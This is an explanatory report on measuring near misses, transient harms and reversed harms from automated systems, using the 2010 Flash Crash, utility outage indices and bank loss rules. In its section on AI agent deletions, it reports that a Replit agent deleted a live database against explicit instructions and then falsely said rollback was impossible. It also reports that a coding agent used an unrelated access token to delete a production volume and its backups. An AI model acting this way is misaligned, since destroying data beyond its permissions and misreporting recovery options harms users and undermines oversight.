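# How to Count Near Misses and Reversed Harms When Estimating Risk from Automated Systems

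## What near misses, transient harms and reversed harms are

Many failures of automated systems cause little or no lasting harm. In a near miss, harm could have happened but didn't. A transient harm happens and then passes without anyone undoing it, as when a trading program drives a price down and the price recovers. A reversed harm ends because somebody undoes it, as when a bank returns money that a payment system sent to the wrong account, or an engineer restores a database that a software agent deleted. Regulators, insurers, safety engineers and forecasters all have to decide whether to include such events in their figures, and at what size, and they disagree. The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, the "Flash Crash", helps show why, because it included all three outcomes and regulators examined it almost trade by trade.

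### The crash of 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling since the morning on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as volume rose. By 2:45:28 p.m. standing orders to buy the contract had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

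That account comes from a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. They say the episode lasted about 36 minutes, with the futures falling 5.1% in the first 13 minutes and rising 6.4% in the next 23.

Shares followed the futures down and up. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, described the afternoon to the Senate two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010). By her account, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 3.9% below the previous day's close at 2:42 p.m. and 9.16% below it five minutes later. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.20%. The index therefore closed about 0.7% above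 the level from which the plunge began. The day's opening and closing prices alone would show a large fall but not the crash.

Some individual securities had much larger price swings. The SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written with the CFTC, counts over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some trades went through at a penny or less and some at $100,000. These prices came from "stub quotes", placeholder offers that trading firms post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept. Once the real buyers had gone, only the placeholders remained. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds.

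### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last price before 2:40. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) put the total at 20,761 canceled trades in 326 securities. The shares in those trades were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. About 70% of the securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

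Trades that didn't reach the threshold for cancellation stood. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold it for $17 did not. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the Dow, fell by about 36% at its worst, and the exchanges cancelled no trades in any Dow company, so sales at that low stood.

The preliminary report sorts ETF trades by how far below the 2:40 price they went through. The bands from 10% to 60% below, on the near side of the cutoff, contain 21,661 trades for $218.7 million, which is more trades than the exchanges cancelled in all securities together. At 2:40 prices, those sellers would have received between $46 million and $84 million more. The range is wide because each band covers ten percentage points. These figures don't include company shares. Across the whole market, about 2 billion shares changed hands in those twenty minutes, and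 more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to the regulators' final report, as cited in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That leaves up to 40 million shares that traded further from their 2:40 price, compared with 5.6 million in the cancelled trades.

Many of the sellers that afternoon sold automatically through stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Small investors use them as protection. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour. If each had sold at 10% below the closing price, she said, those investors lost over $200 million. She offered the 10% as an illustration, so the $200 million shows only the order of magnitude. Some investors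 also faced huge tax bills because of their stop-loss orders, according to the presenter of Marketplace (2011), a US public radio programme, who interviewed Schapiro a year later and contrasted their experience with the common belief that the recovery had left most people unhurt. Selling a share for more than the investor first paid creates a taxable gain, and buying it back the next morning does not remove that gain.

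### One crash, several sizes

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms from automated systems, built largely from press reports. It lists the crash as *Incident 28*, and the live entry now has 30 reports attached. In a copy of that entry, coders using an early classification scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, entered "Harm caused" in the field for near misses and "Short term: $1 trillion unclear of long-term impact" under financial cost. Yet the terms of the Manifold forecasting question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* give the same crash as an example of an event that does not count.

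"Harm caused" is right, but the trillion-dollar figure doesn't measure what sellers lost. It probably came from the press reports and from Wikipedia's *2010 Flash Crash* (2010), which is among the entry's sources and calls the event a "trillion-dollar" crash. InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* gives $862 billion. Both figures describe the fall in the market value of all shares, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, including those nobody sold. If a company has a billion shares at $40 and one panicked seller sells 1,000 of them at $30, the company's market value falls by $10 billion, but the seller loses only $10,000.

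| Measure of the crash | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the market value of all shares | $862 billion to $1 trillion | InvestmentNews; AI Incident Database |
| Cancelled trades, at 2:40 p.m. prices | $212.4 million | CFTC and SEC |
| Loss on individuals' stop-loss orders, if all sold 10% below the close | over $200 million | Schapiro |
| Shortfall on ETF sales at 10% to 60% below the 2:40 p.m. price, which stood | $46 million to $84 million | calculated from CFTC and SEC |
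| Dow at the close, against its level at 2:42 p.m. | 0.7% higher | calculated from Schapiro |

The figure on the top line is about 5,000 times the figure on the third, and the last line shows no loss. A database with a single "cost" field will record whichever of these figures the coder happened to read about.

### The terms

In a hypothetical example, four investors each held 100 shares of a stock that traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m., fell to $10 and then returned to $40. Ana had an order to sell at $9, which the price never reached. Ben had no order and wasn't watching the price. Chloe's stop-loss order sold her shares at $15, but the exchange cancelled the trade that evening. Dan's stop-loss order sold his shares at $24, and the exchange did not cancel that trade.

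Ana had a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the term in this sense and ranks near misses among other events, from least to most serious. The lowest level is a hazard, which is a flaw in the system. A hazard becomes a situation when it is exposed to the outside world, and a situation can turn into an incident, which is either a near miss or, at the highest level, a harm event. Bank rules also apply "near miss" to a loss that the bank quickly and fully recovered, which this report calls a reversed harm. An event is a near miss only in relation to a particular harm. Ana narrowly escaped a forced sale, but the value of her holding collapsed like everyone else's.

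The ladder records how far an event got but not what happened afterwards, which is the only difference between Ben, Chloe and Dan.

Ben's holding fell from $4,000 to $1,000 and then returned to $4,000. This was a *transient harm*, one that occurred and then ended without anyone undoing it. The loss would have been real to him if he had needed to sell that minute to pay a debt. Some people would say he suffered no harm at all, which is fair if he had no need to sell. The fall in the index was also a transient harm, though less clearly, because the five-second pause was deliberate and prices rose after it. But the pause at most stopped the fall. Buyers then brought the price back up for their own reasons, not to undo the harm.

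Chloe's loss of $2,500 is a *reversed harm*, meaning one that someone undid, wholly or partly, by a deliberate act such as a refund, a cancelled trade or a restored backup. Dan's $1,600 is *residual harm*, which is what remains after recovery. Residual harm includes the burden of the recovery itself, so Chloe's case has some too. The exchanges' staff spent an evening agreeing on a rule, and she spent it not knowing whether she still owned her shares. Dan ended up much worse off than Chloe, although she had lost more at 2:50 p.m.

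Dan's case also shows the difference between harm that someone could have undone and harm that someone did undo. The exchanges had the power to cancel his trade but didn't. According to the CFTC and SEC, exchanges normally set the threshold for cancelling trades at 10% to 20% when an erroneous price affects only one or a few securities, but they chose 60% for 6 May because the disruption was so wide. At a 20% threshold, they would have cancelled about 8,000 more ETF trades. They had a reason to hesitate, since cancelling a sale also cancels a purchase, and whoever bought Dan's shares at $24 did nothing wrong. Calling a loss reversible is only a forecast about what people will do after a failure. An analyst who counts every reversible loss as repaid will therefore understate the harm, especially in large events, where the people who decide on reversals have the most to disagree about.

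*Severity* is how bad an outcome is. Actual severity refers to what happened, and potential severity to what could credibly have happened. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which events could have occurred, such as trades, miles or tasks. A *base rate* is the number of events of a defined kind divided by exposure, so it depends on how the event is defined. There were 7.3 million trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled 18,251 of them, or about 2.5 in every thousand. Counting market-wide crashes instead gives one event in the roughly 250 trading days of 2010.

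A *safeguard*, which safety engineers also call a barrier, is anything that stops a failure from causing harm or undoes the harm afterwards. The five-second pause is the first kind and the cancellation rule is the second. A *precursor* is an event that would have become an accident if specified further failures had occurred. Unless those failures are named, the word means little more than "something worrying". The same pause rule had fired several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008, in market conditions that the regulators' staff found similar. Each of those occasions was a precursor if the accident is an uncontrolled cascade of selling and the further failure is that the pause does not work.

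### Three questions that need different counts

People who ask how risky an automated system is may want to know how much harm it has done, how often it fails, or how likely it is to cause a disaster. One set of records rarely provides all three answers without some rearrangement. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, similarly found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because a design that helps one goal tends to hinder the other. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to a body that can fine them.

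The amount of harm done is the total residual harm. That excludes the trillion dollars, the cases of Ana and Ben, and most of Chloe's loss. It includes the losses of Dan and everyone like him, the tax bills and the cost of clearing up. Dan's $1,600 went to his buyer, however, so the total depends on whether buyers' gains are subtracted. By the figures in FOW, about $56 billion of shares changed hands in the twenty minutes. If sellers on average received 2% less than the 2:40 price, they lost about $1.1 billion and buyers gained the same amount. The harm would then be about $1.1 billion if only sellers' losses are counted, and nearly nothing for society as a whole. The recovery of the index does not settle which count is right. For someone who wants to know whether the system hurt people, the sellers' losses are the better figure, because the buyer's gain does not compensate Dan.

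How often the system fails is a separate matter, and recovery doesn't affect it. A crash that reverses in 36 minutes counts as one failure, just like a crash that never reverses. Leaving it out because the money came back would make the system look more reliable than it is. It is harder to say which system failed. The selling program did what its operator had set it to do. The failure lay in how the market absorbed the selling, so the relevant exposure is the number of times the market has received orders of that kind. This has happened more than once, since the preliminary report notes that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. Those uneventful sales belong in the denominator, but press-based databases will never contain them because nobody writes a story about a large order that went through smoothly. The numerator has a similar gap. In the five weeks before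 the crash, the exchanges were already cancelling an average of about 118 trades, presumably per day, and hardly anyone outside the industry would have noticed.

The likelihood of a disaster depends on what stood between the event and something worse. In May 2010, a rule would have halted all US share trading if the Dow had fallen by 10%. It fell by 9.16%, so the halt was not triggered and the crash gave no information about whether it would have worked. The pause in the futures market was triggered when buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. An analyst studying disasters would want to know what happens if that pause is missing or too short, so the crash deserves far more attention than its residual losses alone would justify. How much more is open to dispute. Schapiro called it "clearly a market failure" and pressed for new rules. Kirilenko and colleagues thought that such events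 temporarily shake some participants' confidence but probably have little effect on markets' ability to allocate resources and risks.

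## Measuring how long the harm lasted and what remained

All three of those counts draw on the same facts about each event, and the facts are hard to reconstruct months later. Whoever handles the event should therefore write them down before anyone gives it a severity rating. The record needs:

- the times when the harm started, peaked and ended
- what people restored, who restored it and what the work cost
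- what nobody could restore
- whether the recovery came from a planned safeguard or from luck

Every entry should also record the date it was written, because a loss that looks permanent on the second day may have been reversed by the fifth.

### Deletions by AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr reported that the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters against changing anything. The agent then wrote that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025).

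The rollback was a planned safeguard, and The Stack found it in Replit's quick-start documentation. But the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and SaaStr says the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Using the rollback depended partly on Lemkin doubting the agent.

It is less clear what data was never restored. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the saved state, including database changes, so anything SaaStr had entered since then would have been lost. SaaStr's account omits how old the saved state was, how many hours the company went without its data, and how much staff time the incident took. Meanwhile, the AI Incident Database lists The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) under an incident title ending in "Leading to Loss of Production Data".

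A case from April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and its hosting company wrote about it. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the production database and its backups. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

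In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that people arrived to collect cars the morning after the deletion, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected the billing mismatches to take weeks to clear up. When he wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his customers were working from the old backup and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

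Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Yet the OECD's incident monitor records a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss" in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The 30 hours is probably the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then his customers were already operating again, with gaps, and the missing data had not been recovered, so 30 hours was neither the length of the outage nor the time until the data came back. The entry in the AI Incident Database does mention the recovery.

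Whether luck saved PocketOS depends on which safeguard one considers. Railway keeps off-site backups against hardware failures and natural disasters, and the recovery presumably came from those. Its safeguard against accidental deletion was a 48-hour period in which customers could undo the action, but this covered only deletions made through Railway's website, not the direct software commands that the agent used. Railway has since extended it to both. An accurate entry in the record would therefore be "planned for another kind of failure", which is weaker evidence than "yes" that the next deletion could be reversed. The recovery did not undo Saturday's disruption or give Crane back a day of work, and someone presumably had to merge the bookings rebuilt by hand with the recovered ones.

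Two deletions from autumn 2026 show how much can depend on a copy that the agent cannot reach. On 4 November Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages. He got them back only because the file-storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions out of the agent's reach, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly erased the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition in October. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, says the deletion erased months of work a few weeks before release. The agents made much the same mistake, so the two events would get similar ratings if only the agent's action counted, but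 very different ratings if only the outcome did.

Public sources rarely contain enough detail to fill in the record, so the operator has to supply the missing facts. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. The records had too little information on reversibility or financial loss to analyse either, and for 390 of them the sources did not show how the safeguards had performed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and operators keep logs of an agent's activity and information about its tools for investigators. Their framework concerns the causes of incidents, so an operator who follows it should also record the times and costs of recovery.

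### Adding up harm over time

With the record complete, the total harm is a sum of three terms:

Total harm = (harm per hour × hours, added up over each stage) + value of what nobody restored + cost of recovery

In symbols, H = Σ *i*ₖ*t*ₖ + L + C, where *i*ₖ is the intensity of the harm during stage *k* and *t*ₖ is how long that stage lasted. L and C together make up the residual harm.

Intensity is the harm per hour of being without something, not the value of the thing itself. Suppose a firm loses a $50,000 database for five hours, its idle staff cost $1,000 an hour, and an engineer restores everything for $2,000. The total harm is $7,000, made up of $5,000 in idle time, $0 in permanent loss, and $2,000 for the restoration. The database's $50,000 value would count only if it were never restored.

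The stages matter because people usually recover at different times. In an example from IEEE 1366, an engineering guide that electricity companies use to measure outages, all 1,000 customers on one power line lose power. Crews restore 500 after 45 minutes and another 300 after an hour. Ten minutes later the line fails again for those 800. Taylor County Rural Electric Cooperative Corporation (2008), a Kentucky utility, attached the guide's 2003 edition to a regulatory filing.

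| Time since the start | Customers without power | Customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to 0:45 | 1,000 | 45,000 |
| 0:45 to 1:00 | 500 | 7,500 |
| 1:00 to 2:00 | 200 | 12,000 |
| 1:10 to 1:30 | 800 more | 16,000 |
| Total | | 80,500 |

An estimate based only on the peak and the total length would be 1,000 customers times 120 minutes, or 120,000 customer-minutes, about 50% more than the true figure.

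The opposite error is to stop measuring the harm when the fault ends. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then the update had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

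Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. It did little for those that kept crashing before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike published separate repair steps for these computers in *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). Ten days later, on the afternoon of 29 July in California, about 99% as many Windows computers were connected to CrowdStrike's service as before the update, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this level was hard to distinguish from full recovery. However, the 99% covers all the computers running the software, including those that never crashed. The reading came almost 11 days after the first crash, about 200 times as long as the fault itself lasted.

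The start and end dates of an outage, even when correct, aren't enough to calculate total downtime. Suppose eight million computers crashed and the last one came back after ten days. If they came back at a steady rate, each was down for five days on average, for a total of 40 million computer-days. If instead 90% came back steadily during the first day and the rest over the next nine, the total is only 8 million. A count of the machines still down at the end of each day would have been enough to tell these cases apart. It would also help to know what the machines were for, since an hour without a hospital's admissions terminal does more harm than an hour without a spare laptop.

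### Counting short and long outages separately

A single total can hide a change in the kind of failure. Electricity companies deal with this by drawing a line at five minutes. In the guide, IEEE (2004) calls an interruption that ends within that time "momentary" and a longer one "sustained". Three averages then describe the service:

| Index | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| MAIFI (momentary average interruption frequency index) | Short interruptions per customer | Customers hit by each short interruption, summed, divided by all customers |
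| SAIFI (system average interruption frequency index) | Long interruptions per customer | Customers hit by each long interruption, summed, divided by all customers |
| SAIDI (system average interruption duration index) | Minutes lost to long interruptions per customer | Customers hit × minutes, summed over long interruptions, divided by all customers |

The guide applies SAIDI to one day at a utility with 2,000 customers. An outage of 20 minutes hit 200 of them, one of 1 minute hit 400, and one of 513.5 minutes hit 700. SAIDI for the day is (20 × 200 + 513.5 × 700) / 2,000, or about 181.7 minutes. A single short outage adds little to any measure of time, even when it hits many customers. The calculation leaves out the one-minute outage, which would add only 0.2 minutes even though it accounts for 400 of the day's 1,300 customer interruptions, or 31%.

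An invented example shows what can go wrong when one figure covers both kinds. Every outage here hits every customer of a small utility.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outages of 60 minutes (SAIFI) | 2 | 1 |
| Outages of 1 minute (MAIFI) | 10 | 70 |
| Minutes lost to long outages (SAIDI) | 120 | 60 |
| All minutes lost | 130 | 130 |

Short outages have risen sevenfold, yet the combined figure in the bottom row hasn't changed, and the service looks twice as good when judged by SAIDI alone. A factory whose machines need 20 minutes to restart after every interruption would have lost 370 minutes of production in the first year and 1,550 in the second. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that many customers are sensitive to momentary interruptions, which SAIFI and SAIDI leave out.

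The five-minute cutoff is a disputed convention. The 2012 edition of the guide kept it, but many countries consider it too long, according to Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)*. Momentary outages don't count against a utility's performance, so a manager whose bonus depends on SAIDI has no reason to prevent one-minute outages and a strong reason to restore power in four minutes instead of six. The Kentucky cooperative's yearly table, covering 2002 to 2007, lists only the long-outage indices. Software needs a cutoff that fits its use. A payroll system can often be down overnight without harm, while the Flash Crash did most of its damage within minutes.

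The guide's treatment of repeated attempts also carries over well to automated systems. After a fault, a switch on a power line may open and close several times before the power stays on. MAIFI counts each interruption, while a variant called MAIFI_E counts all those within five minutes as one event. In the guide's example, the same line in the same year has 12.5 interruptions per customer by the first method and 7.25 by the second. An agent that tries a forbidden deletion five times in a minute could likewise be counted as five events or one, so whoever counts has to choose a method and keep to it.

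The other rule is to report extreme days separately. Utilities calculate the threshold for an extreme day from the average and spread of the logarithms of daily SAIDI over the previous five years. In the guide's example month, customers lost power for an average of 287 minutes, 237 of them on a single day. The remaining 50 minutes describe ordinary service much better than the total does. Utilities keep the extreme day on record and analyze it separately.

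### An example log

The following log is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A company runs AI agents that carry out 1,000,000 tasks in a year. In 450 of them, an agent attempts a harmful action, such as deleting a client's files or paying the wrong account. Each of these tasks counts as one attempt, even if the agent retries.

| What happened | Events | Loss per event before recovery | Amount restored per event | Cost of restoring, per event |
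|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocked the action | 400 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The action took effect and staff fully undid it | 40 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| The action took effect and staff undid half of it | 9 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| The action took effect and nobody undid it | 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

The 400 blocked actions are near misses, the 40 are reversed harms, and the nine are partly reversed harms. Setting the restoration cost of those nine at zero is a simplification. Losses total $3.4 million before recoveries and $950,000 after. The rules in force determine which total belongs in the accounts.

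The log also has no times, as is common in real logs, so the first term of the formula can't be calculated. If each of the 40 reversed actions had left a client's staff idle for five hours at $1,000 an hour, as in the database example, that would add $200,000, compared with the $80,000 it cost to restore all 40.

The rows need separate counts for the same reason that short and long outages do. Suppose that next year the fully reversed actions double to 80 and the half-reversed ones fall from nine to seven, with everything else unchanged. Restoration costs rise by $80,000 and unrecovered losses fall by $100,000. The residual harm therefore falls by $20,000, even though the number of harmful actions that took effect rises from 50 to 88.

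## Recording losses before or after recovery: the rules for banks

The losses in the example log come to $3.4 million before recoveries and $950,000 after. Banks face the same choice between two totals, and their supervisors have written detailed rules for it because which one a bank uses can change how much capital it must hold. The main text is *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors whose standards national authorities turn into law. The current version took effect in January 2023. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the measure of a bank's risks that supervisors use to set its capital.

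Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The standard's examples include data entry errors, software failures and the "misoperation" of a model or system, so the definition covers a program that pays the wrong account.

### From gross loss to net loss

*Gross loss* is the loss before any recovery, and *net loss* is the loss after recoveries. A *recovery* is a separate event after the loss in which a third party provides money or some other economic benefit. Insurance payouts, repayments by fraudsters and returned misdirected transfers all count as recoveries, but a lower tax bill does not.

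Banks calculate with net losses, but they may subtract a recovery only once they have the money. Suppose a bank pays €500,000 to the wrong company and books the loss at once:

| Date | What happens | Gross loss | Recovered | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The bank pays the wrong company | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| 20 March | The company agrees in writing to return €450,000 | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
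| 15 April | The bank's lawyers charge €30,000 | €530,000 | €0 | €530,000 |
| 10 June | The company pays | €530,000 | €450,000 | €80,000 |

The written promise does not count as repayment, so a loss that is merely reversible is not treated as repaid. The gross loss includes the legal fees, because the bank paid outsiders to deal with the event, but excludes money spent afterwards on improving the bank's systems.

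Restoring a backup does not count as a recovery in this sense, because no third party pays anything. When a bank fully repairs or replaces a damaged asset, its gross loss is the cost of doing so, plus any clean-up. If it leaves the asset as it is, the gross loss is the fall in the asset's value in the accounts. The $50,000 database that an engineer restored for $2,000 therefore counts as a gross loss of $2,000, with no recovery to subtract. If $50,000 had instead gone to the wrong account and been recovered for $2,000 in outside fees, the gross loss would be $52,000 and the net loss $2,000. Both events have a net loss of $2,000, but the second gross loss is 26 times the first. This makes it hard to compare gross losses between a system that moves money and one that handles data.

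### What a recovery does to a bank's capital

Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The standard sets the amount for operational risk in three steps:

1. The bank takes a percentage of its "business indicator", a figure built mainly from its income and expenses. The rate is 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the next €29 billion and 18% on the rest. The result is the business indicator component, or BIC.
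2. It multiplies its average annual net loss over the past ten years by 15. This is the loss component, or LC.
3. It multiplies the BIC by the internal loss multiplier, ILM = ln(*e* − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8). The multiplier is 1 when the two components are equal and rises when losses are higher.

A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of €120 million + €150 million = €270 million. If it loses €18 million in an average year, its LC is also €270 million, the multiplier is 1, and it must hold €270 million.

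Now suppose the bank sends €100 million to the wrong account and books the loss. The ten-year average rises to €28 million, the LC to €420 million and the multiplier to about 1.145, so the requirement rises by €39 million to €309 million. If the bank recovers the money after two years in court, the average returns to €18 million and the bank no longer needs the extra €39 million. If the rules counted gross losses, the bank would have to hold that extra amount for as long as the error stayed in the ten-year average.

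Losses do not normally affect the capital requirement for banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, and a national supervisor may remove their effect for every bank in the country by setting the loss multiplier to 1. Banks above that size must publish their yearly losses even then. The published figures are net of recoveries, so an outside analyst who relies on them will not see a large error that the bank fully reversed.

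### The threshold and the ten-year window

The calculation includes an event only if its net loss is at least €20,000, though supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. The net loss is the event's total losses minus its recoveries, counting only amounts the bank entered in its accounts during the ten-year window.

An example in the standard shows how a costly event can be excluded. A bank lost €1,000,000 in 2010 and another €300,000 in 2013 from the same event, then recovered €500,000 in 2015. For the window from 2012 to 2021, the 2010 loss is too old to count. That leaves €300,000 − €500,000 = −€200,000, which is below the threshold, so the event is excluded even though it cost the bank €800,000 overall.

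The event also disappears suddenly. In the window from 2010 to 2019, it counts for the full €800,000. One year later it counts as zero, although the €300,000 loss of 2013 is still inside the window. Most of the recovery presumably relates to the larger, older loss, but it now cancels the newer one. An analyst who sees a bank's average losses fall should check whether the bank had a better year or an old loss left the window before its recovery did.

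### Refunds in the next accounting period

When a bank overcharges a client through a system failure and pays the money back, it has lost nothing overall. Whether it records a loss depends on the date of the refund. Take an overcharge of €50,000 at a bank whose accounting period is the calendar year:

| Overcharge | Refund | Client without the money | Loss the bank records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 20 December, same year | 344 days | none |
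| 20 December | 10 January, next year | 21 days | €50,000 |

The second case is a *timing loss*. Under the standard, the bank cannot cancel it by treating the original overcharge as a recovery. Banks must generally include timing losses that are material, span more than one accounting period and create legal risk. The concern is that the first year's accounts showed income the bank had no right to, which may have misled their readers.

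That rule is sensible for auditing accounts, but it ranks these two cases in the wrong order as a measure of what clients suffered. The same can happen wherever a company closes its incident figures by month or quarter and leaves out whatever it has fixed by then. With monthly figures, the company has four weeks to fix an error made on the 2nd but only a day to fix one made on the 30th.

### Quick recoveries and the five-day limit

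Until the current standard abolished the option, large banks could calculate their capital with their own statistical models. The rules did not settle whether the models should use gross or net losses, and a survey of 42 such banks found that they had not agreed either. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft set of guidelines, gives the results:

| Loss figure used in the bank's model | Share of banks |
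|---|---|
| Gross loss after all recoveries except insurance | 43% |
| Gross loss before any recoveries | 29% |
| Net loss, after insurance as well | 14% |
| Another definition | 12% |

These percentages match 18, 12, 6 and 5 banks, which leaves one bank unaccounted for. According to the draft, two banks with the same failures could therefore end up with quite different capital requirements.

The final guidelines, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational Risk* (2011), limited banks to the two most common figures and required them to justify their choice to their supervisor. Banks also had to collect gross losses and recoveries separately. They could not subtract insurance payouts, because a separate rule already limited how far insurance could reduce their capital, but banks do subtract them under the current standard.

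The guidelines also cover quick recoveries, using the example of a bank that transfers money to the wrong party and soon gets all or part of it back. The bank may record a gross loss and a recovery, or it may treat only the unrecovered part as a loss. When it quickly recovers everything, the event is "considered to be a 'near miss'". That wording is in the final text, which the South African Reserve Bank's *Application Process to Adopt the Advanced Measurement Approach* (2015) reproduces for banks to assess themselves against. The only change from the draft is that the losses must be "recognised in financial statements". Neither version specifies how soon the recovery must happen.

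That is a reversed harm, but the same guidelines also apply the term "near miss" to events that never caused a loss, such as a computer failure in a trading room just outside trading hours. Banks may keep records of such events to help find weak controls and construct scenarios, but they do not include them in the loss figures. A bank's near-miss file can therefore contain both failures that happened at a harmless moment and actual losses that somebody repaid, and anyone using the file needs to separate the two first.

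The European Union does set a time limit, and it is still five working days. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) requires banks to leave out any loss that they fully recover within that time, which the 2011 guidelines only allowed. If banks recover only part of a loss in that time, they count the rest in the gross loss. The regulation is now numbered 2026/1167 and entered into force on 23 September 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

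As a result, a "gross" loss in the EU already excludes money recovered quickly. Suppose a bank pays out €10 million by mistake, gets €9 million back after four working days and the last €1 million after three months. Its gross loss is €1 million. If the €9 million had taken six working days to come back, the gross loss would be €10 million. The net loss is zero in both cases. The current Basel standard has no exception for quick recoveries, so under it the gross loss is €10 million either way.

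### A mistaken transfer of €1 billion

In *Question ID 2020_5261*, a national supervisor asks the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, about an example in which a bank means to send another bank €1 million but sends €1,000 million. The other bank returns the money seven days later. The sender is confident of getting it back and never books a loss.

The supervisor thought the bank should report a gross loss, since the money took more than five days to return. The bank thought there was nothing to report. The Authority agreed that the recovery was too slow to count as rapid. It must have counted working days, or included the day of the payment, because a week without holidays has only five working days. But under the reporting rules of the time, a loss counted only once the bank had recognised it in its profit and loss account. The bank never recognised the €999 million there,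 so the reported losses did not include it.

The published answer dates from October 2021. Below it is a paragraph based on the 2014 reporting rules, apparently the Authority's earlier answer. It reaches the opposite conclusion about the same transfer and includes the event in the gross loss. The EU has since repealed the 2021 rules too.

Under the 2021 answer, what a bank records depends on whether it expects to recover the money. A bank that wrote the money off on the first day would have reported a gross loss of €999 million, while one confident of recovery would have reported nothing. Being right about the recovery doesn't make the second bank's record better, because the extra zeros passed through its controls just as easily. The Authority seems to have seen the problem, since it added that the event fully met the definition of operational risk and that the bank should consider it in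 its own risk management.

The Basel standard partly addresses this with "pending losses", which have a definite financial impact but are still held in a temporary account. Banks should include these in their loss data if they are material. It is debatable whether a transfer has a definite financial impact while the sender expects the money back.

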